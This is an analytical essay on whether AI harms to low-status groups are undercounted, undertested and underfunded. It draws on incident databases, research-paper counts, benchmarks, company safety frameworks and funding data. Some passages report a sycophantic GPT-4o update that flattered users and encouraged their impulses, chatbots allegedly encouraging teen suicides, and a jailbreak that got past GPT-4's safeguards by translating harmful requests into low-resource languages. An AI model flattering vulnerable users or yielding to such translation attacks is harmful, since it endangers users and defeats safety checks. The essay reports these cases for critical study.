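The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. AI databases break this assumption because they draw on much of the same news. Suppose 500 incidents reached the news and another 1,500 never did. One database lists 40 percent of the incidents in the news, and the other independently lists 30 percent. They list 200 and 150 incidents and share 60, as before, so the formula still gives 500. That is the number of incidents that reached the news, but the true total is 2,000.

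If the databases describe the same crash differently and a researcher fails to match the two entries, the overlap looks too small and the estimate of the total comes out too high. Using databases that deliberately cover different countries or languages would have the same effect. But an estimate from two databases built from the same news will usually be too low, and the error will be worst for the groups that reporters rarely cover.

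Lists from different kinds of sources work better. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examined cases of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, among people serving in the US military at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. One list contained 62 percent of the known cases among people who hadn't deployed to the war but only 34 percent among those who had. Another contained 42 percent of the cases among people who hadn't deployed and 59 percent among those who had. A researcher with only one list could have reached the wrong conclusion about which group had the higher rate of ALS.

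Known cases came to 0.57 a year per 100,000 deployed personnel and 0.38 per 100,000 others, a ratio of 1.5. Adjusting for missing cases raised the rates to an estimated 0.76 and 0.44, a ratio of about 1.7, so underreporting had hidden part of the difference between the groups. Underreporting could also hide part of the difference in AI harms between rich and poor people, but nobody can adjust for it without lists of cases that cover both groups.

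Useful lists of AI incidents might come from benefit appeals, legal aid offices, hospitals and consumer complaints. A researcher would also need to estimate how many people each missing incident harmed, since one incident might harm a single person or a thousand families. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does this for migrants, whose deaths often go unrecorded, using several reporting systems to estimate both the number of incidents and the number of deaths.

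### Reporting duties and active searches

Companies know more about their systems' failures than reporters do, but rarely volunteer the information. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them. Since 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors have recorded public responses from the developers and users of the systems involved. Richards and colleagues found responses to 5.8 percent of new incidents. They also found tentative evidence that when AI harms companies and other organizations, they get fuller responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. That fits the idea that a victim's power matters, but only 48 incidents in the database had any response.

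Laws that require companies to report incidents could fill some of these gaps, but the existing ones are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems to national authorities, and those involving the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. It doesn't require anyone to combine or publish these reports. California's reporting requirement, and one that New York will introduce in 2027, apply only to a handful of leading AI developers. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system, but not harms such as wrongly stopped welfare payments. Neither state requires the reports to be published.

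Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a mandatory reporting system specific to AI in May 2026. Paeth and colleagues note that Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to report algorithmic discrimination, but Mengesha and colleagues don't list this duty.

US securities law requires public disclosure for the benefit of investors. Companies must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents and found that, in half of them, the company had not disclosed that kind of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The share without such disclosure was 41 percent for harms to individuals or organizations, 53 percent for harms to groups of people and 78 percent for harms to society as a whole.

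In 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, never mentioned that kind of harm in its filings, though it did mention harmful content, which covers the abusive message to the student. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. Victims who can sue or persuade a regulator to impose a fine are more likely to cost a company money, so their legal and political power could affect what it discloses even if nobody there thinks about their status.

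Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the relevant kind of risk in 85 percent of incidents involving demeaning or discriminatory treatment of social groups, compared with 3 percent since then. Part of this improvement may be superficial, because a general sentence that lists discrimination among AI's risks counts as disclosure. Companies began to disclose many kinds of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and seldom in response to their own incidents.

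Mandatory disclosure can still be useful. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But a mine operator knows when a miner breaks a leg, while a company may not know that its software has treated someone unfairly, and disclosure rules can't reveal harms that nobody has recognized.

Researchers can find some harms by actively looking for them. A Stanford team tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of Black and white Americans matched by age and gender. On average, the systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. A Black user might notice bad transcripts but would have no way of knowing that white users got better ones.

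Company data can reveal harms that are too private for the news. OpenAI published figures on how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly. Mengesha and colleagues extended these figures to all chatbots in the United States and estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of such conversations roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60 percent to about a third, a change that the databases could not show. Most of the conversations with bad responses probably didn't end in injury, so the estimates aren't comparable with the handful of individual cases in the databases. The estimates also assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which may be wrong for the companion apps popular with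 teenagers.

Searches also miss some harms, because researchers choose where to look and companies choose which figures to release. The Stanford team's recordings came from five US cities, so they can't show how well the same systems work for someone in Lagos.

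## What AI researchers and labs test for

The gap in speech recognition became known because one team decided to measure it. Other researchers also choose what to study, and many place their work in one of two fields. AI safety research focuses on capable systems that are misaligned (acting against their developers' intentions), misused or out of control. AI ethics research focuses on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. If researchers in the faster-growing field seldom study harms to low-status people, those harms may go untested even after someone has documented them.

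### Race in 69,290 conference papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted how often each field deals with race, and with harm to Black people in particular. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought takes the white, middle-class man as its standard human being. They argue that if AI safety has inherited that standard, its researchers will see a threat to him as a catastrophe and a threat to Black people as mere bias. They stated in advance what they expected to find and which results would prove them wrong.

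The study covered 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into safety, ethics, reliability or everything else. Its instructions were to put borderline papers in safety or ethics so that they would get a second look. That left 8,374 candidates. A later version of the model then assessed whether safety or ethics was at least as important to each paper as its other goals, and recorded the methods, harms and racial groups that the abstract mentioned. The final set had 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

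The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of accepted conference papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). By 2025, safety had narrowly overtaken ethics. The table compares the two fields over all six years.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
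| Use evidence from systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Mention race | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

Only eight safety papers mention race, six of them just as an attribute in a dataset. Ethics papers don't commonly name Black communities either; 77 do. More than half of the 254 papers with a real focus on race refer only to racial or ethnic minorities in general.

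To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a second language model on samples of the papers. The two models almost always agreed about which papers named Black communities, and they agreed 85 percent of the time about harm to people. After allowing for chance, agreement was lowest on whether a paper was committed enough to safety or ethics to stay in the study. One of the researchers then labeled all 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original model in 96. The original model's four mistakes on Black communities were all papers it had missed, so the true count is probably somewhat above 77. These checks can't catch errors that both models made, and both used the same definitions.

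### How much depends on the definitions

Under those definitions, research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless a paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. A paper showing that a chatbot gives Black users worse advice would therefore usually be excluded from the count of safety papers that mention race. Silva and Oduro accept that their definitions produce part of the result, but they offer three measures that, in their view, don't depend on how the model classified a paper.

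One of these is how often safety papers mention race, which clearly depends on it. Another is the vocabulary of race-focused papers. Only 3 of the 254 describe the racial harm in safety terms, but that may mostly be because "bias", the usual word for such harm, counts as an ethics word.

The conferences where the papers appeared are better evidence. Three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 papers focused on race, although they published only 2.5 percent of all the papers. About 1 in 12 papers at those conferences focused on race, compared with about 1 in 170 at language processing conferences and 1 in 1,800 at machine learning conferences, where most safety research appears.

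Ethics papers focused on race made up about 5 percent of all the safety and ethics papers the conferences accepted in 2020 (17 of 352) and about 3 percent in 2025 (69 of 2,495). Research on race grew faster than the conferences did, but research on AI's harms as a whole grew even faster, and most of that growth was in other subjects. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and they held at 5 to 7 percent of all accepted papers, though their share slipped to 4.2 percent at the general conferences.

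The finding that no paper names Black communities is weaker than it sounds because it is based only on titles and abstracts. A paper on toxic chatbot answers might break down its results by race in the main text and still count as not mentioning race. For the 11 percent figure, an abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk didn't count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper on how to stop someone from using AI to start a pandemic could be left out.

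Few safety papers mention people, but that doesn't fully explain the absence of Black communities from them. About 2.3 percent of ethics papers that mention harm to people name Black communities, assuming that all 77 ethics papers that name them also mention such harm. At that rate, about 6 of the 246 safety papers that mention harm to people would name Black communities, but none does. The definitions could account for this difference. Silva and Oduro also don't count the safety papers that name higher-status groups, so it is hard to tell from their results whether safety researchers overlook Black people or write about models and hardly ever about people.

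Silva and Oduro go further and conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their data can't establish this, because they didn't measure severity. Safety researchers don't write many papers on catastrophes either. Just 28 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, cover control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, so the 254 race-focused papers outnumber them nine to one. Nearly three quarters of safety papers concern interpretability (how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (teaching it to behave as intended). The 1.3 percent understates the attention to catastrophes, though, because some of that other work aims to prevent them and companies publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities in their own reports.

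Several of the race-focused papers show that AI safety tools, such as toxic-language filters, disadvantage speakers of African American English. The model classified all of these papers as ethics. An engineer who read only the safety literature could improve a filter's score without learning that it blocks some people's ordinary speech.

### Two communities and their tests

AI safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own fields, which limits the chance that safety researchers will hear about such findings from colleagues. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five percent of the papers supplied more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, so many of those connections could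 be lost if a few people changed jobs.

The two fields are less separate than those figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51 percent of those with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, though a single incidental keyword was enough to count. Roytburg and Miller also define safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro, whose model matched 81 percent of their ethics labels but only 27 percent of their safety labels. It classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning.

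Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from the safety side that ethics researchers often call for justice or inclusion, which an engineer can't easily turn into a change in a model's training. If that's right, some harms get fewer tests because nobody has worked out how to write them, not because of the victims' status. But ethics researchers have written many tests. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, found 791 measures in 257 computing papers, nearly half of them concerning fairness.

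Those measures are also spread unevenly, with about 90 percent covering fairness, transparency, privacy and trust, and few covering dignity, responsibility and the other principles on the researchers' list. Nearly nine in ten fairness measures assess the model or its output. Rismani and colleagues found little documentation of how such measures relate to the harm people experience, so safety research isn't the only field that relies on scores rather than people's experiences.

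Yu, Engelmann and colleagues' *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and counts any effort to prevent harm from AI as safety. Under that definition, tests for bias are a familiar kind of safety benchmark, which confirms how much Silva and Oduro's finding of zero depends on their narrower definition. Even so, Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks rarely use what ethics researchers have learned about AI harming vulnerable groups more than others. About 81 percent of the benchmarks test only for risks that their designers had already listed.

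Only 36 of the 210 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those justify their scale. About 79 percent rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share it fails to refuse by how common such requests are. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 500 of every million requests concerned self-harm and 1,400 concerned hateful or toxic content. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of the self-harm requests in one benchmark and 95.1 percent of the hateful ones. Per million requests, the expected numbers of failures are

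500 × (1 − 0.978) = 11 and 1,400 × (1 − 0.951) ≈ 69

The refusal rates look nearly the same, but one failure would be six times as common as the other. Even the corrected figures give every failure the same weight, though one answer that helps someone hurt themselves may well matter more than six insults. Adjusting the gap for severity would also require knowing who received the answers, which these benchmarks don't record.

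### Which languages researchers test

Safety research also covers English speakers much better than speakers of other languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 on the safety of language models. Researchers had studied English about ten times as often as Chinese, and the gap between English and other languages was growing. Half of the papers that covered only English never named the language they studied, as if their results applied to every language.

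Speakers' low status can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese is the language of a rich and powerful state with leading AI companies. Yong and colleagues surveyed papers from one family of international conferences, and researchers working in Chinese may publish elsewhere. Low status is a more plausible factor for Hausa or Yoruba, whose speakers are on average much poorer, but those languages also have fewer digital texts and fewer people researchers can hire to label them.

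*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviewed 50 studies of languages with little training data. African languages had fewer safety benchmarks than languages from other regions, and benchmarks translated from English missed harms rooted in local life. In one of the studies, one of OpenAI's open models told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. An American benchmark would be unlikely to cover those products, even if it were translated into Hausa.

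Some weaknesses in these languages mainly endanger people who don't speak them. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time by translating harmful English requests into languages with little training data, compared with less than 15 percent for widely used languages. Someone in Ohio could use a translation program the same way to plan an attack there. Companies therefore have a reason to test Zulu even if they care only about English speakers, but tests for such attacks wouldn't reveal whether a model gives bad advice in Hausa.

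Some remedies take little effort. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which translating a text into English and then checking it for toxicity worked better for most of these languages than checking it directly. Other researchers built a filter for Southeast Asian users from local and translated examples in nine languages, and it blocked far more attacks than a standard filter designed around English. These results suggest that at least part of the gap comes from a lack of effort rather than a technical limit, though they don't explain why researchers made the effort for some languages and not others.

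### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Many tests depend on people to label a chatbot's answers safe or unsafe. Developers often reduce these labels to a single verdict by majority vote. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a collection that keeps each rater's labels, along with the rater's gender, race and age. In one part, 104 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot.

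A majority vote can hide a group's view. Suppose 20 of the 104 raters are Black, and 16 of them call an answer unsafe, as do 25 of the other 84. That makes 41 raters (39 percent), so the official label is "safe", although 80 percent of the Black raters disagreed. A developer who trains a filter on that label will teach it to let the answer through.

A safety label depends on a cutoff, so it can change if one group of raters scores everything as more harmful by the same amount, even though a ranking of risks would stay the same. Replacing cautious raters with relaxed ones would make the same chatbot look safer.

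Ratings depend on who gives them. In-house experts, who write the guidelines and oversee safety testing, also labeled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority in 34 percent of cases. That comparison concerns job and training, so it doesn't show how much race or gender matters. Comparing groups' averages alone wouldn't settle that either, since any two small groups will differ somewhat by chance. *GRASP* (2023) sets out a method for testing whether people in a group agree with one another more than with outsiders, and applies it to the same conversations. The groups include some that combine characteristics, such as young Black women.

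Even experts disagree about how a chatbot should answer people in serious distress. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists who judged ChatGPT's answers agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A company still has to choose one standard to train its model on, and the clinicians it consults will influence that choice.

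### From a listed risk to a safeguard

AI companies run many tests, but a bad result has the most formal consequences when the test is part of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on when a model needs extra safeguards. For each risk the policy lists, the company describes the level of capability at which the risk would become serious and tests each new model against that level. If a model reaches it, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security.

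OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the tests that the company ran before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological risk if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's more powerful version could do this, but rated it High as a precaution and turned on the safeguards for that rating.

The same card reports tests for hateful and threatening content, which the framework doesn't cover. The faster version of GPT-5 did significantly worse on these tests than the model it replaced. OpenAI released it and promised improvements. The company had added safeguards against a biological attack even though the evidence was uncertain, but it didn't delay this release despite clear evidence of a decline on threatening content. A biological attack could kill more people, which may justify the different treatment,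 but the comparison shows how much depends on whether the framework covers a harm.

Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. In August 2026 OpenAI rated its updated GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and tested whether they could dangerously speed up AI's own improvement. Frameworks focus on these risks partly because of the argument that the largest harms should come first, and partly because capability thresholds suit these risks better. A weak model can't help design a pathogen but a strong one might, so it makes sense to test when a model becomes capable enough. A crude program can reject Black job applicants just as effectively as an advanced one, so a capability threshold would make little sense for discrimination.

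These reasons concern the kind of harm, not the status of its victims. A pandemic would kill people of every class and race, and probably more of the poor. Status could still matter indirectly, through who writes the lists. Silva and Oduro point out that companies write their frameworks internally, without consulting the communities that AI affects. Companies also choose which risks to list. In April 2025, OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the risks that its framework covers before release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

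Two companies have put everyday harms into their frameworks. Silva and Oduro report that NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also develops models, includes unlawful discrimination at scale and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review any such risk. People judge the risk in that review, and no capability threshold has to be met to trigger it. Cohere includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, such as discriminatory outcomes. It sells mainly to other businesses, which may worry more about a discrimination suit than about a bioweapon. If so, its customers' legal exposure could explain why Cohere includes these harms, without any special concern for the victims. Neither framework shows that the company's models discriminate less.

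### When chatbots began to face tests for emotional reliance

Companies sometimes add tests for harms that are neither catastrophic nor caused by an attacker. Since late 2025, OpenAI has routinely tested whether its models encourage unhealthy emotional reliance and how they respond to users with delusions or mania. OpenAI added these tests during a series of lawsuits about named users, so they are a useful case for studying what leads a company to act.

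The table gives the main dates.

| Date | Lawsuits and publicity | OpenAI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | | Begins training models not to give instructions for self-harm |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, 14 | |
| May 2, 2025 | | Already tests answers about suicide, but emotional reliance is still only a research topic |
| Early August 2025 | The press has reported on "AI psychosis" for over a month | Admits that GPT-4o missed signs of delusion and dependency |
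| August 7, 2025 | | Says it is developing benchmarks for emotional dependency and distress |
| August 26, 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, 16, sue OpenAI over his death | Publishes its plans sooner than it had intended |
| October 27, 2025 | | Adds emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests |

Both families alleged that a chatbot had encouraged their son's suicide. Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate characters, agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible for Raine's death, as Fortune (2026) reports.

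Liability can't explain why OpenAI began to work on suicide. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the Raine suit, dates the company's training on self-harm to early 2023, well before Garcia sued anyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that the company was also testing answers about suicide months before the Raines sued. The later announcement accordingly calls the suicide tests "longstanding" and only the other tests new.

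On May 2, 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was studying emotional reliance but that this research wasn't yet part of its checks before release. It was explaining a failed update to GPT-4o from a week earlier, which had made the model sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger, doubts and impulses. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days. It also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year before.

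This looks like new data prompting new tests. By August 7, before the Raine suit, OpenAI was consulting clinicians about how to define and measure emotional dependency. But liability could have played a part even then, because Garcia's suit against Character.AI was already under way and lawyers at any chatbot company would have noticed it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge had let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that free-speech law protected a chatbot's output.

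Of the possible reasons for the change of pace that summer, publicity has the most direct evidence. Landymore writes in *Delusional Thinking* that OpenAI gave reporters the same stock answer about AI psychosis for over a month before conceding in a blog post that GPT-4o had fallen short. On August 26, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to do so at once. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to credit the tragedy rather than the suit. OpenAI also could not respond to the two separately, since the Raines' complaint had brought their son's case to national attention.

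The evidence best fits a sequence in which the sycophancy failure and changes in how people used chatbots prompted the work, and publicity sped it up. The new standard tests came two months after the Raine suit, so liability could have hastened their adoption, but tests already in development might have been ready by October anyway. Internal messages could help settle this if the lawsuits make them public. So could the dates when other chatbot companies adopted similar tests, especially those that had not been sued.

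OpenAI published its counts of distressed users on the same day as the new tests, so the counts don't establish that the data came first. It estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company could have searched for these conversations earlier. It acknowledged in August that its safeguards had at first prioritized acute self-harm, and that may be why it knew less about the other problems.

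What a company tests for seems to affect how its models behave. The August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard in 77 percent of difficult conversations about suicide, an area where the company had years of practice, but in 50 percent of those about emotional reliance and 27 percent of those about other mental health emergencies. By October the scores were 91, 97 and 92 percent, respectively. The three sets of conversations may not be equally difficult, and OpenAI wrote both the standard and the automated grader. Clinicians saw a smaller but still large improvement, with 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than from the older GPT-4o.

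OpenAI made both new tests part of its safety review before release in November 2025, and it was still running mental health tests in August 2026. The tests remain separate from the framework's ratings for weapons and cyberattacks, so a poor score doesn't automatically trigger safeguards the way those ratings do. In May 2025 the company had promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when they were hard to measure. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

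People in a mental health crisis aren't a powerful group, so this case counts against the idea that companies test only for harms to high-status people. But the people who sued are a narrower group than the people in distress. Before a family can sue, it has to find the conversations, connect them to the death and hire a lawyer. Ten known suits against OpenAI and Character.AI by the end of 2025 involved six adults and four minors, seven of whom had died by suicide, according to the psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026). The first complaint to focus on disabled users reportedly came only in mid-2026 (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*).

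The new tests could still protect many people who would never sue, because OpenAI applies the same model to everyone. But people may not benefit equally. By August 2025, OpenAI had begun adapting its crisis resources to the United States and Europe, and it planned to add other markets later.

OpenAI could also find these harms in its own records once it decided to look, because the people in danger were typing to its product. The households in the rural district never typed anything into the fraud-detection program, so its developer might have a record of every family the program flagged and still not know which of them had done nothing wrong, unless someone outside the company paid to find out.

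## Which harms research funders pay to reduce

Foundations, governments and AI companies pay outside researchers to study AI's harms, but their budgets alone can't show whether these funders neglect some victims. That would also take a measure of how much harm each group suffers, which nobody has for AI. Medical research is easier to check. US death certificates record people's race and what they died of, and the government publishes its research grants, so a researcher can compare spending on diseases that kill similar numbers of people.

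### Dollars per death

In the 1980s, activists protested that the US government was doing too little about AIDS. AIDS eventually received more research funding than any other disease, according to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012). Groups representing other patients then complained that their diseases got fewer "dollars per death". Politicians adopted the measure and pressed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, to match its spending more closely to mortality. NIH officials preferred to set priorities on scientific grounds.

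In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best (2012) followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, using data on federal spending, deaths, patient groups' tax records and testimony before Congress. The number of large nonprofits campaigning on diseases rose from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003. Diseases with strong groups received millions of dollars more than others. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* reports that every $1,000 of lobbying was associated with $25,000 more federal spending on the disease the next year. Lobbying may not have caused all of that increase, since groups have more reason to lobby when they expect Congress to be generous. But a second study, of 955 rare diseases, also found that lobbying affects NIH grants, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying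 Does Influence NIH Research Funding*.

Advocacy also changed whom politicians thought they were helping. They had previously funded the scientists who made the best case, on behalf of the public. Patient groups persuaded them to see the money as help for people with a particular disease, so it began to matter whether those people seemed to deserve it. The Society Pages gives muscular dystrophy as an example of a disease whose patients seem blameless, while people may blame lung or liver cancer patients for smoking or drinking. Funding for those two cancers grew more slowly than Best's model predicted from their death tolls and the strength of their advocates.

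A stigmatized disease can still attract funding. Many Americans blamed people with AIDS for their illness, yet AIDS became the best-funded disease after patients and their allies organized. With pancreatic cancer, the problem is that patients often die too soon to campaign.

Healio's *Patient-led advocacy changed distribution of medical research funding* (2012) reports that advocacy drew money away from diseases affecting disadvantaged groups, such as women and Black people. Those diseases probably received a smaller share of a growing budget, since *Budget Battles* (Best, 2019) found that disease lobbying was rarely zero-sum and worked best when the NIH budget was growing. When medical research competed with other federal spending, it was favored over programs that redistributed more. Poor people may therefore have lost more outside medical research than within it.

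Dollars per death is a crude way to adjust spending for severity. It doesn't count reductions in pain or disability, so research on severe arthritis would look wasteful beside research on a rare fatal disease, as would research on wrongly stopped welfare payments.

### Industry trials and public grants

Public and private funders can have opposite priorities. *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* (Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues, 2025) covers 96 diseases from 2000 to 2019. Drug companies don't disclose their spending on each disease, so the researchers counted industry-sponsored clinical trials instead. For public funding, they used only grants that the NIH had solicited, roughly 30 percent of the total, and excluded those that scientists had proposed themselves.

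They measured how heavily each disease falls on Black Americans with a ratio:

(Black deaths from the disease / all Black deaths) ÷ (white deaths from the disease / all white deaths)

If a disease causes 2 percent of Black deaths and 1 percent of white deaths, its ratio is 2. Sickle cell disease and HIV have high ratios, and osteoporosis has a low one.

Cabral and colleagues then compared diseases with different ratios but similar death tolls, numbers of scientific publications (a sign of how promising research looks) and medical spending (a sign of how much a new drug could earn). A one-unit rise in the ratio, such as from 1 to 2, was associated with 18 percent fewer industry trials and 23 percent more NIH funding (20 and 21 percent if the logarithmic model's results are converted approximately). A disease with 26 industry trials a year, the average in the data, would have about 21 if its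 ratio were one unit higher. Neither kind of funder consistently favored men's diseases over women's.

The contrast between the two kinds of funder suggests that the direction of any bias depends on the funder's incentives and rules. If the low status of Black patients simply reduced research on their diseases, both should have spent less. A drug company has to earn back the cost of its trials, while the NIH answers to Congress and can deliberately fund what companies neglect. Cabral and colleagues don't claim to know why the two differ, but they say the NIH may favor diseases affecting Black Americans as a form of affirmative action, or may be strategically filling gaps left by industry.

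Profit doesn't easily explain the whole gap in industry trials, because the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for medical spending. But current spending is an imperfect guide to future profit. Spending on a disease may be low because nobody has developed a good drug for it.

Companies might also find it harder to recruit Black patients for trials, because of mistrust or because fewer live near major medical centers. To test this, Cabral and colleagues looked at publicly funded trials, which should face the same difficulty. They found no significant relationship with the ratio and concluded that recruitment was unlikely to be the main cause. But recruitment could still explain much of the gap, because in the fullest version of the model, the estimated shortfall in public trials was about 70 percent as large as the one in industry trials.

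Both main results are also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for industry runs from almost no difference to about 32 percent fewer trials. The interval for the NIH runs from about zero to 52 percent more funding, though the estimate is less uncertain without adjusting for medical spending. HIV may account for part of the NIH result, since it disproportionately affects Black Americans and had gained exceptional funding through activism. Cabral and colleagues don't report a check that excludes HIV.

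The public money makes up for only part of the shortfall. Cabral and colleagues estimate that if race played no role, industry would run 12 percent more trials on diseases that disproportionately affect Black Americans, and the NIH would spend 18 percent less on those diseases. The NIH's extra spending equals only about 10 percent of the cost of the missing trials. Public research tends to encourage later industry trials, so the extra spending might bring back about 80 percent of the missing trials, but that figure depends on an uncertain estimate of how strongly companies respond to public research.

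The NIH result doesn't necessarily contradict Healio's account of Best, because the two studies cover different years and Cabral and colleagues' measure leaves out most NIH grants. Advocacy could also have shifted money toward well-organized patients while NIH officials used their own programs to shift some back.

Both kinds of funder put more money into diseases that killed more people, but far from in proportion to the deaths. Other things being equal, a disease that killed ten times as many people had about 1.8 times the NIH funding and 1.4 times the industry trials. A common disease therefore tends to get much less money per death than a rare one, whoever has it. Comparing a common disease among Black Americans with a rare one among white Americans could easily make this pattern look like racial bias.

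### What AI funders pay for

Funding for research on catastrophic AI risks has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and developing the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026). The largest grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, was expected to receive more than $70 million over two years.

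Coefficient Giving says it aims to make progress on the most important and neglected problems in preparing for transformative AI. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* lists misuse, accidents and loss of control among the risks. The funder is hurrying because it thinks such AI may arrive within a few years and wants organizations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, also focuses mainly on global catastrophic risks.

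Coefficient Giving has a much smaller program for other AI harms to poor people. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* offers $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI could affect health and incomes, with particular attention to the global poor. Its examples include tracking job losses in call centers and content moderation, and helping regulators in poorer countries oversee automated hiring. The program excludes catastrophic risks, which the main AI fund covers. Even $30 million would be at most 3 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

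The funder also runs a growing global health program, so this difference is poor evidence that it cares less about poor people. Its grantmakers often judge proposals by importance (how much success would matter), neglectedness (whether the work would happen without the grant) and tractability (whether the team can do it). The call for proposals describes work on low- and middle-income countries as relatively neglected, which counts in an applicant's favor. A proposal to study a low-status group's problems could score well on neglectedness but poorly on tractability if nobody has the data or staff to do the work.

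A separate coalition focuses more on AI's effects on workers, citizens and communities. Ten US foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, pledged $500 million over five years through Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Their five priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. The harms they mention include the replacement of workers, the theft of artists' work and risks from automated decisions about credit.

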